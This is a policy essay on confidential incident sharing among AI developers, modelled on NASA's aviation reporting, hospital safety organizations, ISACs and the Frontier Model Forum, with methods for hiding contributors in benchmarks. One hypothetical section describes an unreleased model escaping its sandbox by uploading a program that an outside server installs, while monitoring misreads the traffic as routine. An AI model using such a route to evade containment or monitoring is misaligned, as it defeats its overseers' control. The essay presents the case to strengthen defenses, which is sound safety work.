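The returned strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. The pilot can stay anonymous unless the FAA brings a case, and can then use the strip to claim the waiver. But the waiver covers only the FAA's penalties and does not stop an airline from firing the pilot or a passenger from suing.

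The FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality. Reports have grown from about 400 a month in the early days to about 10,000, probably more because of that record than because of the legal promise. By April 2026, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports. It costs about $3 million a year to run, or roughly $24 for each report expected in 2025.

### Whether the reports make flying safer

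The best evidence that the system works comes from individual corrections. After an alert in 2023, an FAA office confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction. NASA also says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 rule that bars nonessential cockpit activity during critical parts of a flight.

It is much harder to show an effect on accidents. Flying has become safer since 1976 for many reasons, and NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The reports also don't measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file them. A rise in reports may mean that a hazard is growing or just that more people are willing to report it.

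Recorded flight data can fill some of these gaps. In 2007, the FAA and the airlines began the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS). MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, holds data from the airlines' flight recorders and reports from their employees. Its agreements with the airlines restrict the data to safety work, and it combines them so that no airline sees a named rival's record. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the program had 45 airlines and 15 business operators as members by August 2015, and that even the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had to sign an agreement in 2012 to obtain summarized data case by case.

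A flight recorder captures events that a crew didn't notice or would rather not mention, but somebody still has to look at the data. Nobody looked closely enough before January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people in the worst American air disaster in years. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, gave Congress the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

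From February 2020 to October 2024, airline pilots filed 85 reports with their companies' programs about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, or about 18 a year. In tracking data, helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month, though most of those encounters were not near-collisions. Helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airplanes 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. That is almost four times the rate of the pilots' reports, although pilots and controllers also filed reports in other systems.

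ASIAS could have used the tracking data but did not actively monitor it. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, belonged to ASIAS but had no access to that data. It reviewed collision warnings from its own planes, but often several months after the event. The Army did not belong to ASIAS, and pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the crash. Homendy cites research that found pilots stay silent because filing takes effort, they fear the consequences and they doubt anything will change.

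The last of these doubts was reasonable in Washington. After a near miss in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or eliminating the part of the helicopter route where the crash later happened, but the FAA did neither. An automated system flagged 874 events near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* quotes an NTSB investigator who said that FAA managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

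One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners. Nobody had routinely told operators about such events. A neutral body for AI should therefore collect accounts of incidents, alert the developers who can fix each problem, require them to answer by a set date and publish how many of its alerts went unanswered.

### Legal privilege for hospitals

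NASA also adapted its process for health care. *PSRS Reporting Process*, by Connell and Ingebretson, describes nearly the same steps, including returning the strip and destroying the originals. But most American hospitals that share reports externally use a patient safety organization, which collects accounts of errors from many hospitals, analyzes them and advises the hospitals on prevention.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, reports that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization are legally privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain them or use them in court. The hospital can therefore leave its name on a report and answer questions about it for months. The Act also prohibits hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith, and lets the government fine people who disclose protected material.

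The privilege does not cover a patient's medical record, and hospitals can't hide other records by sending them to a patient safety organization. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. Developers would face the same dispute over any report they used both for a voluntary program and to meet a legal duty.

Evidence that these organizations improve safety comes largely from their customers. In a survey that the health department's inspector general published in 2019, 59 percent of general hospitals worked with one, and 80 percent of those said its feedback had helped prevent harm. Hospitals also can't report errors they miss. The inspector general found in 2012 that their internal reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. The national database that the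 Act envisaged did not publish its first figures until 2019.

A privilege would do most to ease the fear that a written warning will end up in court. It should cover what a developer writes for the neutral body but leave the original logs available to injured people and regulators, as the 2005 Act leaves medical records available.

### A containment failure at developer C

Suppose developer C is testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. The model can install software from a local copy of a public code library. C's engineers believe the model can only read from this library, but the model can also upload to it. The model uploads a program, and a server outside the sandbox automatically installs it, which gives the model a route to the internet. C's monitoring system classifies the traffic as routine updates, and an engineer discovers the escape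 nine hours later because of an unusual bill.

Firm C sends a full account of an incident to a neutral body. An analyst then has to judge whether engineers at firms A, B, D and E could use each detail to recognize C.

| Detail in C's account | How it could identify C | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| The model's code name and test scores | Former employees know the name, and few models score that high | "A highly capable model" |
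| The type and number of chips | Perhaps only C uses that type at that scale | Left out |
| The date and the nine-hour delay | Rivals may remember an interruption in C's service | "Several hours", with no date |
| The labels that C's monitoring gives to traffic | C described them in a public safety case | "Monitoring treated the traffic as routine" |
| The upload permission and automatic installation | Many companies have similar systems | Kept in full |

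The most useful lesson remains, which is that a sandbox is not closed if the model can write to something that a computer outside it will run. The other developers can try uploading a harmless file from inside their own sandboxes, turn off automatic installation, and stop their monitoring from treating traffic as safe just because it comes from a familiar source.

The published version would be much less useful for judging C. Readers would not learn how capable the model was, whether it had been looking for a way out, or how C's monitoring compares with theirs. Reviewers of C's safety case would still need the full account, under the protections of a clean team.

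A can identify the source of even a perfectly edited account if B, D and E each tell a journalist that it wasn't theirs. All five should therefore agree never to confirm or deny that an account is theirs. The neutral body could also wait until it has accounts from several developers and publish them together, but the delay would leave other developers exposed to the same flaw.

A better solution for urgent cases is for the body to request a check without mentioning an incident. For example, it could ask all five firms to test whether a model can upload to any library that outside servers use. If the body regularly sent similar checks based on its own research, a new one would reveal little about whether any firm had just had an accident. The request would be somewhat less persuasive, because engineers take a warning more seriously when they know the failure really happened.

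Some incidents cannot be disguised. If C's model breaks into another company, the victim will know and journalists may soon find out. C should then publish under its own name, and the neutral body can focus on the technical details that C does not want to make public.

De-identification can't protect an engineer who reports without C's permission from C itself. NASA can hide a pilot among many thousands, but perhaps ten people maintain C's sandbox, and their managers would recognize the story at once. A ban on retaliation might protect the engineer, if the engineer could afford to enforce it.

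A body for five developers would also receive far fewer reports than NASA's system does. If each developer reported 20 incidents a year, the total would be 100, which is too small for reliable statistics but would let experts spend weeks on each incident. They could examine logs as well as the developer's account, which would help because people leave out whatever embarrasses them. The body would need better security than NASA's system, because its files would describe recent flaws in the world's most capable models.

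### Where AI developers can report now

Existing channels protect information better than they protect the people who report it. In 2024, MITRE began an exchange for AI security incidents where organizations can submit accounts and trusted members receive anonymized versions. It offers confidentiality but can't waive government penalties. Because it focuses on security, it also resembles the threat exchanges that banks and other industries run for their members.

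California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but a developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so C might not have to report the model's escape unless the model had deceived C to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The office must protect trade secrets, but it resembles the FAA more than NASA because it also enforces the Act.

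Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), comes closer to the aviation design. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accept voluntary reports of confirmed or suspected AI incidents and build a public database from them. The bill defines a safety incident as any event that materially increases the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment. C's escape would probably qualify even though nobody was hurt.

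The bill would exempt the reports from federal and state disclosure laws, and sending one would not waive trade secret protection or any other legal privilege. Those provisions would answer two of C's main objections. NIST would also have to anonymize the people and organizations affected, unless they agreed to be named. It is less clear whether C would count as "affected" by its own model's escape, since NIST would have to identify causal factors, including the AI system, and with only five companies in the industry, naming the system would reveal its developer.

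NIST would have to consult the developer, C, before publishing anything about a safety incident. C could point out a detail that would identify it, or press for a milder account. If someone else reported the incident, the consultation would also alert C to that. The bill invites reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers, a list that does not clearly include an engineer at C who acts alone.

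NIST has long set standards without punishing companies, which makes it a plausible counterpart to NASA. But the same bill would weaken that position by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, and NIST's director to notify the Attorney General of violations. Fines would start at $100,000 a day. C might hesitate to tell an agency with that duty about an unreleased model's escape, just as pilots hesitated to confess to the FAA. Congress could avoid the conflict by giving the incident reports to a separate office that is barred from sharing them with the officials who enforce the release rule.

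Without waiting for Congress, the five developers could hire a nonprofit to receive reports, protect them by contract and send out checks. The contract could bar each developer from punishing its employees for reporting, but it could not stop a court from demanding the files. The nonprofit would therefore have good reason to follow NASA's practice and destroy the original reports after extracting the lessons, unless the law required it to keep them.

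## Running an information-sharing center

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization through which firms in one sector share information about threats, mostly cyberattacks. A bank that discovers an attack wants to warn other banks within minutes, before the same criminals reach them, whereas NASA's analysts can take days to read a pilot's report because the lesson will still be useful next month.

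The American centers date from May 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63. Private companies owned most of the country's power lines, telephone networks and payment systems, so the directive encouraged them to set up centers that would gather and analyze reports and pass on warnings. Financial firms opened their center, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Its members now operate in about 75 countries and hold roughly $100 trillion in assets.

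### How a warning reaches other banks

Suppose a bank employee opens an email attachment that installs malicious software. The bank's security team finds the software and works out which server controls it. The team sends FS-ISAC the server's address, a digital fingerprint of the file and a short description of the email, but no customer data. It can sign the report or submit it anonymously. Only vetted members can use the system, so readers know that even an anonymous report comes from a real financial firm.

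FS-ISAC's analysts compare the report with others, judge how serious the threat is and send out an alert. Other banks can load the server's address straight into their filters. Sharing the address reveals little about the sender's prices or strategy, and the sender may need a warning from someone else next week. When attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic in September 2012, the banks used FS-ISAC to tell each other what the traffic looked like and which defenses worked.

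Members pay for the analysts through annual dues, which rise with firm size. In the 2010s, FS-ISAC charged a small bank a few hundred dollars a year and the largest banks about $50,000. Five AI developers would each have to pay far more, but still a trivial amount compared with what they spend on training models.

The sender labels each report under the Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of security teams called FIRST maintains. The current version has five levels:

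- **Red:** only the individual people who receive it, such as those in a meeting.
- **Amber+Strict:** people in the recipient's organization who need to know.
- **Amber:** the same people, plus the organization's clients if they need the information to protect themselves.
- **Green:** the wider security community, but not the public.
- **Clear:** anyone.

B could label the working instructions for its jailbreak red and a general warning green. But the labels restrict only disclosure, so an engineer at A who heard about B's training method in a red meeting could still use the method.

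The labels also have no legal force of their own. A center has to enforce them through its membership agreement, usually by suspending or expelling the offender. FS-ISAC can easily manage without one bank among thousands, but a center with only five developers would lose a fifth of its sources by expelling one, so the threat of expulsion isn't very convincing there.

### Who contributes and who only receives

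A member can read every alert without ever sending one. There is little evidence on how many do this, because ISACs rarely publish how many of their members contribute. The most useful figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a federal program through which companies and agencies exchange machine-readable warnings. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume of warnings had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major contributor had stopped sharing. Since the loss of one contributor helped cause such a large drop, many of the program's members probably receive far more warnings than they send.

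Members that receive information without sharing any are less of a problem in banking than among AI developers. Large banks benefit when a small bank reads their warnings, because criminals can use the small bank to get into the payment system, whereas an AI developer that only receives information is a direct rival getting free security research.

The Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members are mostly security companies, requires each member to share a minimum amount of information. This works for items that are plentiful and easy to count, such as server addresses. But a developer may find only a few serious jailbreaks a year, and a quota would tempt it to pad its reports with trivial ones. A better rule would require each developer to report, within a few days, any flaw in its own model that probably affects other models too. The center's staff could check compliance by asking once a year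 for each developer's internal list of jailbreaks.

### Legal protection that keeps expiring

In their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the American antitrust agencies reasoned that data about threats is highly technical and very different from current or future prices and output, as Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* explains. Companies still needed safeguards to limit the exchange of competitively sensitive information, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014). The statement offered no safe harbor, a rule that makes conduct lawful if it meets stated conditions. Venable noted in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that companies had wanted one, and doubted that the statement would lead to much more sharing.

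Congress provided stronger protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies that meet its conditions from lawsuits and antitrust claims over sharing cyber threat information with each other or the government. Information they send to the government is exempt from public records requests, and sending it does not waive legal privilege. The companies must share for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

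The Act covers only part of B's file. An attempt to steal B's model is plainly a cyber threat, and a hole in B's monitoring could count as a security vulnerability. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a poison is harder to classify, because nobody has broken into a computer or damaged any data. Reviewers' opinion of B's safety case would almost certainly fall outside the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he said Congress should update them.

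Congress first has to keep the Act in force. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). After another brief lapse, President Trump signed an extension on February 3 that lasted through the end of September and covered the earlier gap retroactively (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

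As of early December 2026, the Act therefore has only days left. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long extension to include limits on government pressure over online speech. If the Act expires, it will protect only information that companies have already shared.

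The lapses seem to have done little harm to established centers. The security chief of Health-ISAC, which serves hospitals and other health organizations, said the first lapse had almost no effect on sharing among members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Daniel hasn't seen much change either, but he suspects the uncertainty has discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. AI developers are among those organizations. A hospital that has traded warnings for ten years will probably carry on for a few months without the Act, but B's lawyers would be approving something the company has never done.

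Companies have also lost a way to talk to the government in private. Federal advisory committees normally have to hold open meetings and publish records. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which began in 2006, was exempt, so officials and companies could discuss weaknesses in closed meetings. The Department of Homeland Security ended it in March 2025.

In February 2026, the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was still developing a replacement, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A CISA official noted that CIPAC's charter never mentioned cybersecurity. He said the new framework would include working groups on particular topics and give a voice to companies that had no clear place in CIPAC. Both changes are improvements, but developers would care more about the exemption from open-meeting rules. Until a replacement has that exemption,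 a developer that describes a flaw to officials and rivals in the same room can be less sure that the discussion will stay private.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, is the closest thing AI developers have to an ISAC. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share, and all the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum had already tried a simpler approach, such as helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several ways of jailbreaking models.

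The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns).
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, including who might be responsible and what methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

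The first two resemble what banks tell FS-ISAC. The third could be much more sensitive, because a developer that reports a new ability may reveal what it is about to sell. The Forum's announcements don't make clear whether members share anything about unreleased models.

Members may use the information only for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out. If B reported its jailbreak through the Forum, A could use the report in ways like these:

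| Permitted use | What A might do with B's jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the people who use it |
| Safe development of models | Generate artificial examples and fine-tune its own model to resist them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if the jailbreak succeeds |
| Model evaluations | Add it to A's safety tests |
| Safeguards | Improve the filters that should stop it |
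| Safety research | Study why it works |
| Safety guidance development | Revise A's internal safety policies |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Search for signs of it in A's traffic |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check A's own systems for the same weakness |

The list lets A fix its own models, which a narrow nondisclosure agreement would forbid. It also gives A wide latitude, because fine-tuning a model to close a "known safety gap" often makes it more reliable in general, and A's engineers would find it hard to separate the safety benefit from the commercial one. B can probably accept that when it shares a jailbreak, but not when it shares its training methods.

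None of the nine purposes clearly includes judging another member. Member A may test its own systems with member B's information, but the agreement does not expressly let A write a report on whether B's safeguards are good enough. A peer review program would need a tenth purpose or a separate agreement.

### What the Forum has achieved

By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used shared information to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it said the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

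This is more encouraging than Cotra's remark that private sharing between labs is very difficult in practice. Both accounts could be true, because a list of jailbreaks is much easier to share than a detailed explanation of how a company monitors its agents. But the Forum gave no example of an improvement, so outsiders can't tell whether members fixed serious flaws or only adjusted their filters slightly.

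The Forum has not published the agreement's text or disclosed how many reports members exchange, which members send them, how quickly recipients act on them, or what happens to a company that uses a report for a forbidden purpose. Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of unfixed jailbreaks would be very useful to criminals. But publishing the total number of reports and the penalties for misuse would not help an attacker, and it would let outsiders judge whether the agreement has much effect.

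A reader of the agreement would also want to know whether members can report anonymously. With only six members, anonymity would be weak anyway, because even the style of a jailbreak may suggest which company found it.

The Forum plans to admit outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies on a trial basis, and is exploring exchanges with governments. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members. A wider group would discover more flaws and leave fewer companies exposed to them, but it would raise the risk of a leak. Membership may also be awkward for companies that others suspect of causing some of the threats.

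In his June testimony to Congress (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026), the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, called the arrangement a "side agreement" and asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Export controls matter because giving restricted technical information to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even if both people are in California. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government.

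### Sharing evidence of adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation means copying a model's abilities without its developer's permission. The copier sends the model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Meserole warns that this transfers the abilities without the safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. The details are not public. Sharing would help because a copier can spread its questions over hundreds of accounts at several companies, so that no account looks unusual. If A finds 50 suspicious accounts and tells B which payment details and patterns of questions they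 have in common, B can search for the same signs in its own records.

Companies that agree not to serve a certain customer after sharing information may have organized a boycott. If each one instead examines the evidence and decides for itself whether to close an account, the exchange resembles a bank's warning about a criminal server. The risk of organizing a boycott helps explain why members have avoided discussing countermeasures, even though some share information for detection. The 2026 antitrust bill would protect some of these exchanges.

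Distillation is an unusually favorable case for cooperation. The copier threatens all three companies' profits as well as public safety, so each has a commercial reason to help the others catch it. Cooperation against a common competitor is weak evidence that rivals would show each other their own mistakes.

### Government-backed efforts

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026, a CISA official called the plan a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said the government did not want to duplicate what private groups were already doing. By early December, no one had announced its opening.

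IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, thinks the new center is unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools that attackers use, that existing centers already discuss it, and that the government can already send them what it knows. Meserole agrees that building on existing channels would be faster. Both speak for organizations that a new center could displace, but they have a good point about hackers who use AI to write better phishing emails, since banks and hospitals already have somewhere to report those.

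The argument is weaker when the AI model is the source of the problem. A power company's security team can block an email, but it can't fix a flaw in how B's model resists jailbreaks or work out why the model escaped from a test. Developers need a group that understands such failures. The Forum already provides one for its six members, so an AI-ISAC would be most useful if it connected them with smaller developers and with the companies that run their models.

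GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, has moved much faster. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, and the White House launched it on July 14, saying it had already begun receiving reports. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), it collects reports of flaws that AI tools find in widely used software, removes duplicates, decides which are most urgent, and sends some to an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where the people who found a flaw can work with the software's maker on a fix. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that GOLD EAGLE mainly coordinates repairs instead of ordering them.

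At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the information. K&L Gates warns that sending a report to a university-run platform might not count as sharing with the federal government under the 2015 Act. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's caution that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. Experts whom Geller (2026) interviewed in August for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

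GOLD EAGLE would be the wrong place for B's safety case, because it deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, but its choice of host is worth copying. The Carnegie Mellon institute that runs the platform is a federally funded research and development center sponsored by the defense department. Such centers must stay independent and generally may not compete with private industry, so companies can give them sensitive data with less fear that they will become rivals. A body that reviewed AI developers could use the same legal form, but it would have to disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsored it.

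CISA also has a playbook, published in January 2025, that explains how companies can voluntarily report AI security incidents and vulnerabilities and what the agency may do with the information. About 150 specialists helped shape it in two exercises based on imaginary incidents. It is a guide to an existing partnership and creates no new protection. Daniel says that CISA has since sent fewer alerts, which he attributes to cuts in staff and money, so a developer might reasonably wonder how much help it would get in return for reporting.

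### Why a sharing center can't judge a safety case

Members of a sharing center mostly tell each other about outsiders. A firm that warns a rival about a hacker loses nothing and helps protect the rival from attack. But if the firm tells the rival that its own monitoring has been missing a third of its agents' traffic, the rival could use that information to win over customers, and the firm may get nothing useful in return.

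The sender also decides what to send. This works for warnings, since a bank that has spotted an attack usually wants others to know. But reviewers of a safety case need to examine things B would rather they didn't, and to ask for records B has not offered. A center cannot tell whether B has left something out of its reports, and it does not give an opinion on whether B's safeguards are adequate.

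| Class | What B could send to a sharing center | What peer reviewers would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conclusions | Notice that it has changed its mind about a risk all developers face | The full argument, and a right to dispute it |
| Incidents | The attacker's methods, or a cause that other developers can check for | Logs that show what B missed and for how long |
| Evaluations | Test questions that others can run on their own models | Results for B's unreleased model |
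| Safeguards and their flaws | A jailbreak that works on several models | Weaknesses peculiar to B |
| Training methods and unreleased capabilities | A warning that models may soon acquire a dangerous ability | The training records behind B's safety claims |
| Commercial plans | Nothing | Nothing |

A center could still make reviews better. Reviewers could try every jailbreak in the Forum's collection on B's model and check how long B took to fix the ones its rivals had reported. This would be a more objective test than most, because B could not claim it had never heard of the problem. The center could also pass the reviewers' general lessons on to developers who took no part in the review.

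But using the collection as an exam might make it less useful. Companies would have a reason to submit jailbreaks that embarrass their rivals more than themselves, and a developer that was slow to fix its model might prefer not to receive warnings at all. Similarly, the Forum's May brief advises against any design in which sharing information triggers a duty to report it to regulators, because companies would then share less. The developers should therefore let reviewers use the jailbreaks but leave the record of who sent and received each one with the center's staff. If the reviewers want to know how quickly B responds to warnings, they can ask B for its own repair log.

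## Publishing benchmarks that hide each contributor

A benchmark lets a firm compare itself with its competitors without seeing any one competitor's figures. An independent body collects the same measurements from every firm, combines them and shows each firm how it compares with the group. If developer B takes nine days to fix a serious jailbreak, it would like to know whether its rivals take two days or twenty. A sharing center can warn B about a particular jailbreak, but it doesn't collect comparable figures on repair times. Benchmarks work well in industries with hundreds of similar plants, but when only five firms contribute, it can be easy to work out individual firms' numbers from the combined figure.

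### How oil refineries compare themselves

Solomon Associates, a consulting firm in Dallas, has compared oil refineries since the early 1980s. By 2014, its study of fuel refining included 313 refineries with about 85 percent of the eligible capacity (Cagnolatti 2017, in *Energy Industry Trends and Insights from Wellhead to Downstream Products*).

Refineries differ so much that their raw costs are hard to compare, so Solomon divides each refinery into process units and rates each unit by the energy, labor and maintenance it needs. For its Energy Intensity Index, Solomon multiplies the amount that passes through each unit by a standard energy use for that type of unit and adds up the results, according to Concawe, the European refiners' research association. Solomon then divides the refinery's actual energy use by this total and multiplies by 100. If a refinery runs 100 tonnes through a unit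 with a standard of 2 gigajoules per tonne, and 40 tonnes through one with a standard of 5, its standard total is 400 gigajoules. If it actually used 440, its index is 110, which means it used 10 percent more energy than the standard. The index can be used to compare the efficiency of simple and complicated refineries.

Solomon's staff check the figures before they calculate anything, because one refinery that enters barrels as tonnes would distort everyone's average. They then sort the refineries into peer groups. *Refining Sector Fitness Check Step 1* (Ellerington, 2015) describes a study of European refining in which Solomon used nine regions and five levels of complexity. Solomon set the boundaries between the four more complex groups so that none had fewer than five refineries in either the first or the last year of the study. It also grouped Lithuania with Denmark, Finland and Sweden.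 Lithuania has only one refinery, so a national average would have been that refinery's figure.

Solomon Associates' *Fuels Study* shows each participant how its refinery ranks worldwide, in its region and in its peer group, and how far it lags behind the best performers. In a typical benchmarking report, a firm sees its own rank and the group's averages but not the other firms' names. Solomon doesn't sell its studies to the public and restricts how third parties may use the data.

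Clients can also ask Solomon for customized peer groups. Any benchmarking firm that offers these has to check each new group against the ones it has already reported. A client that gets the average for ten refineries, and then the average for nine of the same ten, can calculate both totals and subtract one from the other to find the tenth refinery's figure.

### The numbers American lawyers used to rely on

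For about 30 years, American companies could look up how much disguise a benchmark needed. The Justice Department and the FTC had described a safety zone for exchanges of price information in health care, which they would not normally challenge. National Law Review's *Vanishing Safety Zone* lists its conditions:

- A third party manages the collection.
- The data are more than three months old.
- At least five firms contribute to each statistic, and none accounts for more than 25 percent of it.
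- Recipients can't identify any particular contributor's prices.

WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) recounts that in 2014 the FTC applied the zone beyond hospitals, to industries in general. The Justice Department also cited it in guidance for human resources staff, who often compare salaries.

The Justice Department withdrew its statements in February 2023, and the FTC withdrew its own that July. The Department called them "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing", according to American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*. Lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2023) warned of greater uncertainty for benchmarking they had once presumed lawful. ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces Withdrawal of Information Sharing Safety Zone* advised companies to review their information exchanges with antitrust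 counsel.

The agencies have not published new thresholds, so lawyers now have to apply the general legal test to each exchange. The old numbers are still a sensible starting point, although meeting them no longer guarantees protection. A company that falls well short of them would have to explain why its benchmark was safe anyway. The American Action Forum, a think tank, asked the agencies in its *Comments for the Record* to bring back a rule of this type, with a minimum number of contributors, a maximum market share, or both.

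### How a mean reveals one developer's number

Suppose developers A to E report 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 serious incidents for the same year. A neutral body keeps the five figures secret and publishes only their mean, which is 6.

Anyone can multiply the mean by five to get the total of 30. If A, B, C and D pool their figures, they get 12 and can infer that E's figure is 18. A contract could forbid them to pool, but it wouldn't protect E if all four had already disclosed their incidents in public safety reports. E can also subtract its own 18 from the total and learn, without anyone's help, that the other four average 3.

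The benchmark would have failed the old safety zone, which limited each firm to 25 percent of the total, because E supplies 60 percent. With the other four firms reporting a combined 12, E could have reported at most 4. Five firms can rarely meet the limit unless their figures are very similar.

Readers may also be able to work out a new member's figure. Suppose E joined this year, and last year's published mean for A to D was 3. If their figures have not changed, last year's total was 12, this year's is 30, and E's number is again exactly 18. If each of the four figures might have risen or fallen by up to one, a reader could still place E between 14 and 22. To prevent this, the neutral body would have to withhold the mean whenever a firm joined or left, or wait until several did so at once.

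Statistical agencies have the same problem when one company dominates an industry. Many use a dominance rule: they withhold a total if its largest *n* contributors account for more than *k* percent of it. With *n* = 1 and *k* = 50, an agency would withhold the developers' total because E alone accounts for more than half of it. With *n* = 2 and *k* = 75, it would publish the total, since D and E together account for only 73 percent. Agencies often keep their thresholds secret, because a reader who knows them can narrow down the hidden figures. They also have to withhold related totals that would let a reader calculate the missing one by subtraction.

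A dominance rule doesn't account for what competitors already know. Another common test, the p-percent rule, is based on how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure. D can subtract its own 4 incidents from the total of 30 and conclude that E had at most 26. That is 44 percent too high, so an agency concerned only about estimates within 10 percent would publish the total. But if D guesses that A, B and C had about 3 incidents each, its estimate for E falls to 17, which is within 10 percent of the true figure.

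Giving each developer its own rank would reveal more. If D learns that it had the second-highest number of incidents, it knows that A, B and C had at most 4 each, so E must have had between 14 and 26. The median is much safer because it is 3 with or without E. For the same reason, it hides the most important fact in the data, that one developer had far more incidents than the rest.

### Adding random noise

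Differential privacy mathematically limits what a published statistic can reveal about any one contributor, whatever else the reader knows. The neutral body adds random noise to the result before publishing it. A method is differentially private with parameter ε if changing one firm's value can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. A smaller ε gives stronger protection and requires more noise.

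The amount of noise depends on how much one firm could move the result. If every developer's count lies between 0 and 20, changing one count can move the mean of five counts by at most 20 ÷ 5 = 4. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls evenly on both sides. The distribution's scale is the maximum movement divided by ε, here 4 ÷ 1 = 4, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 5.7.

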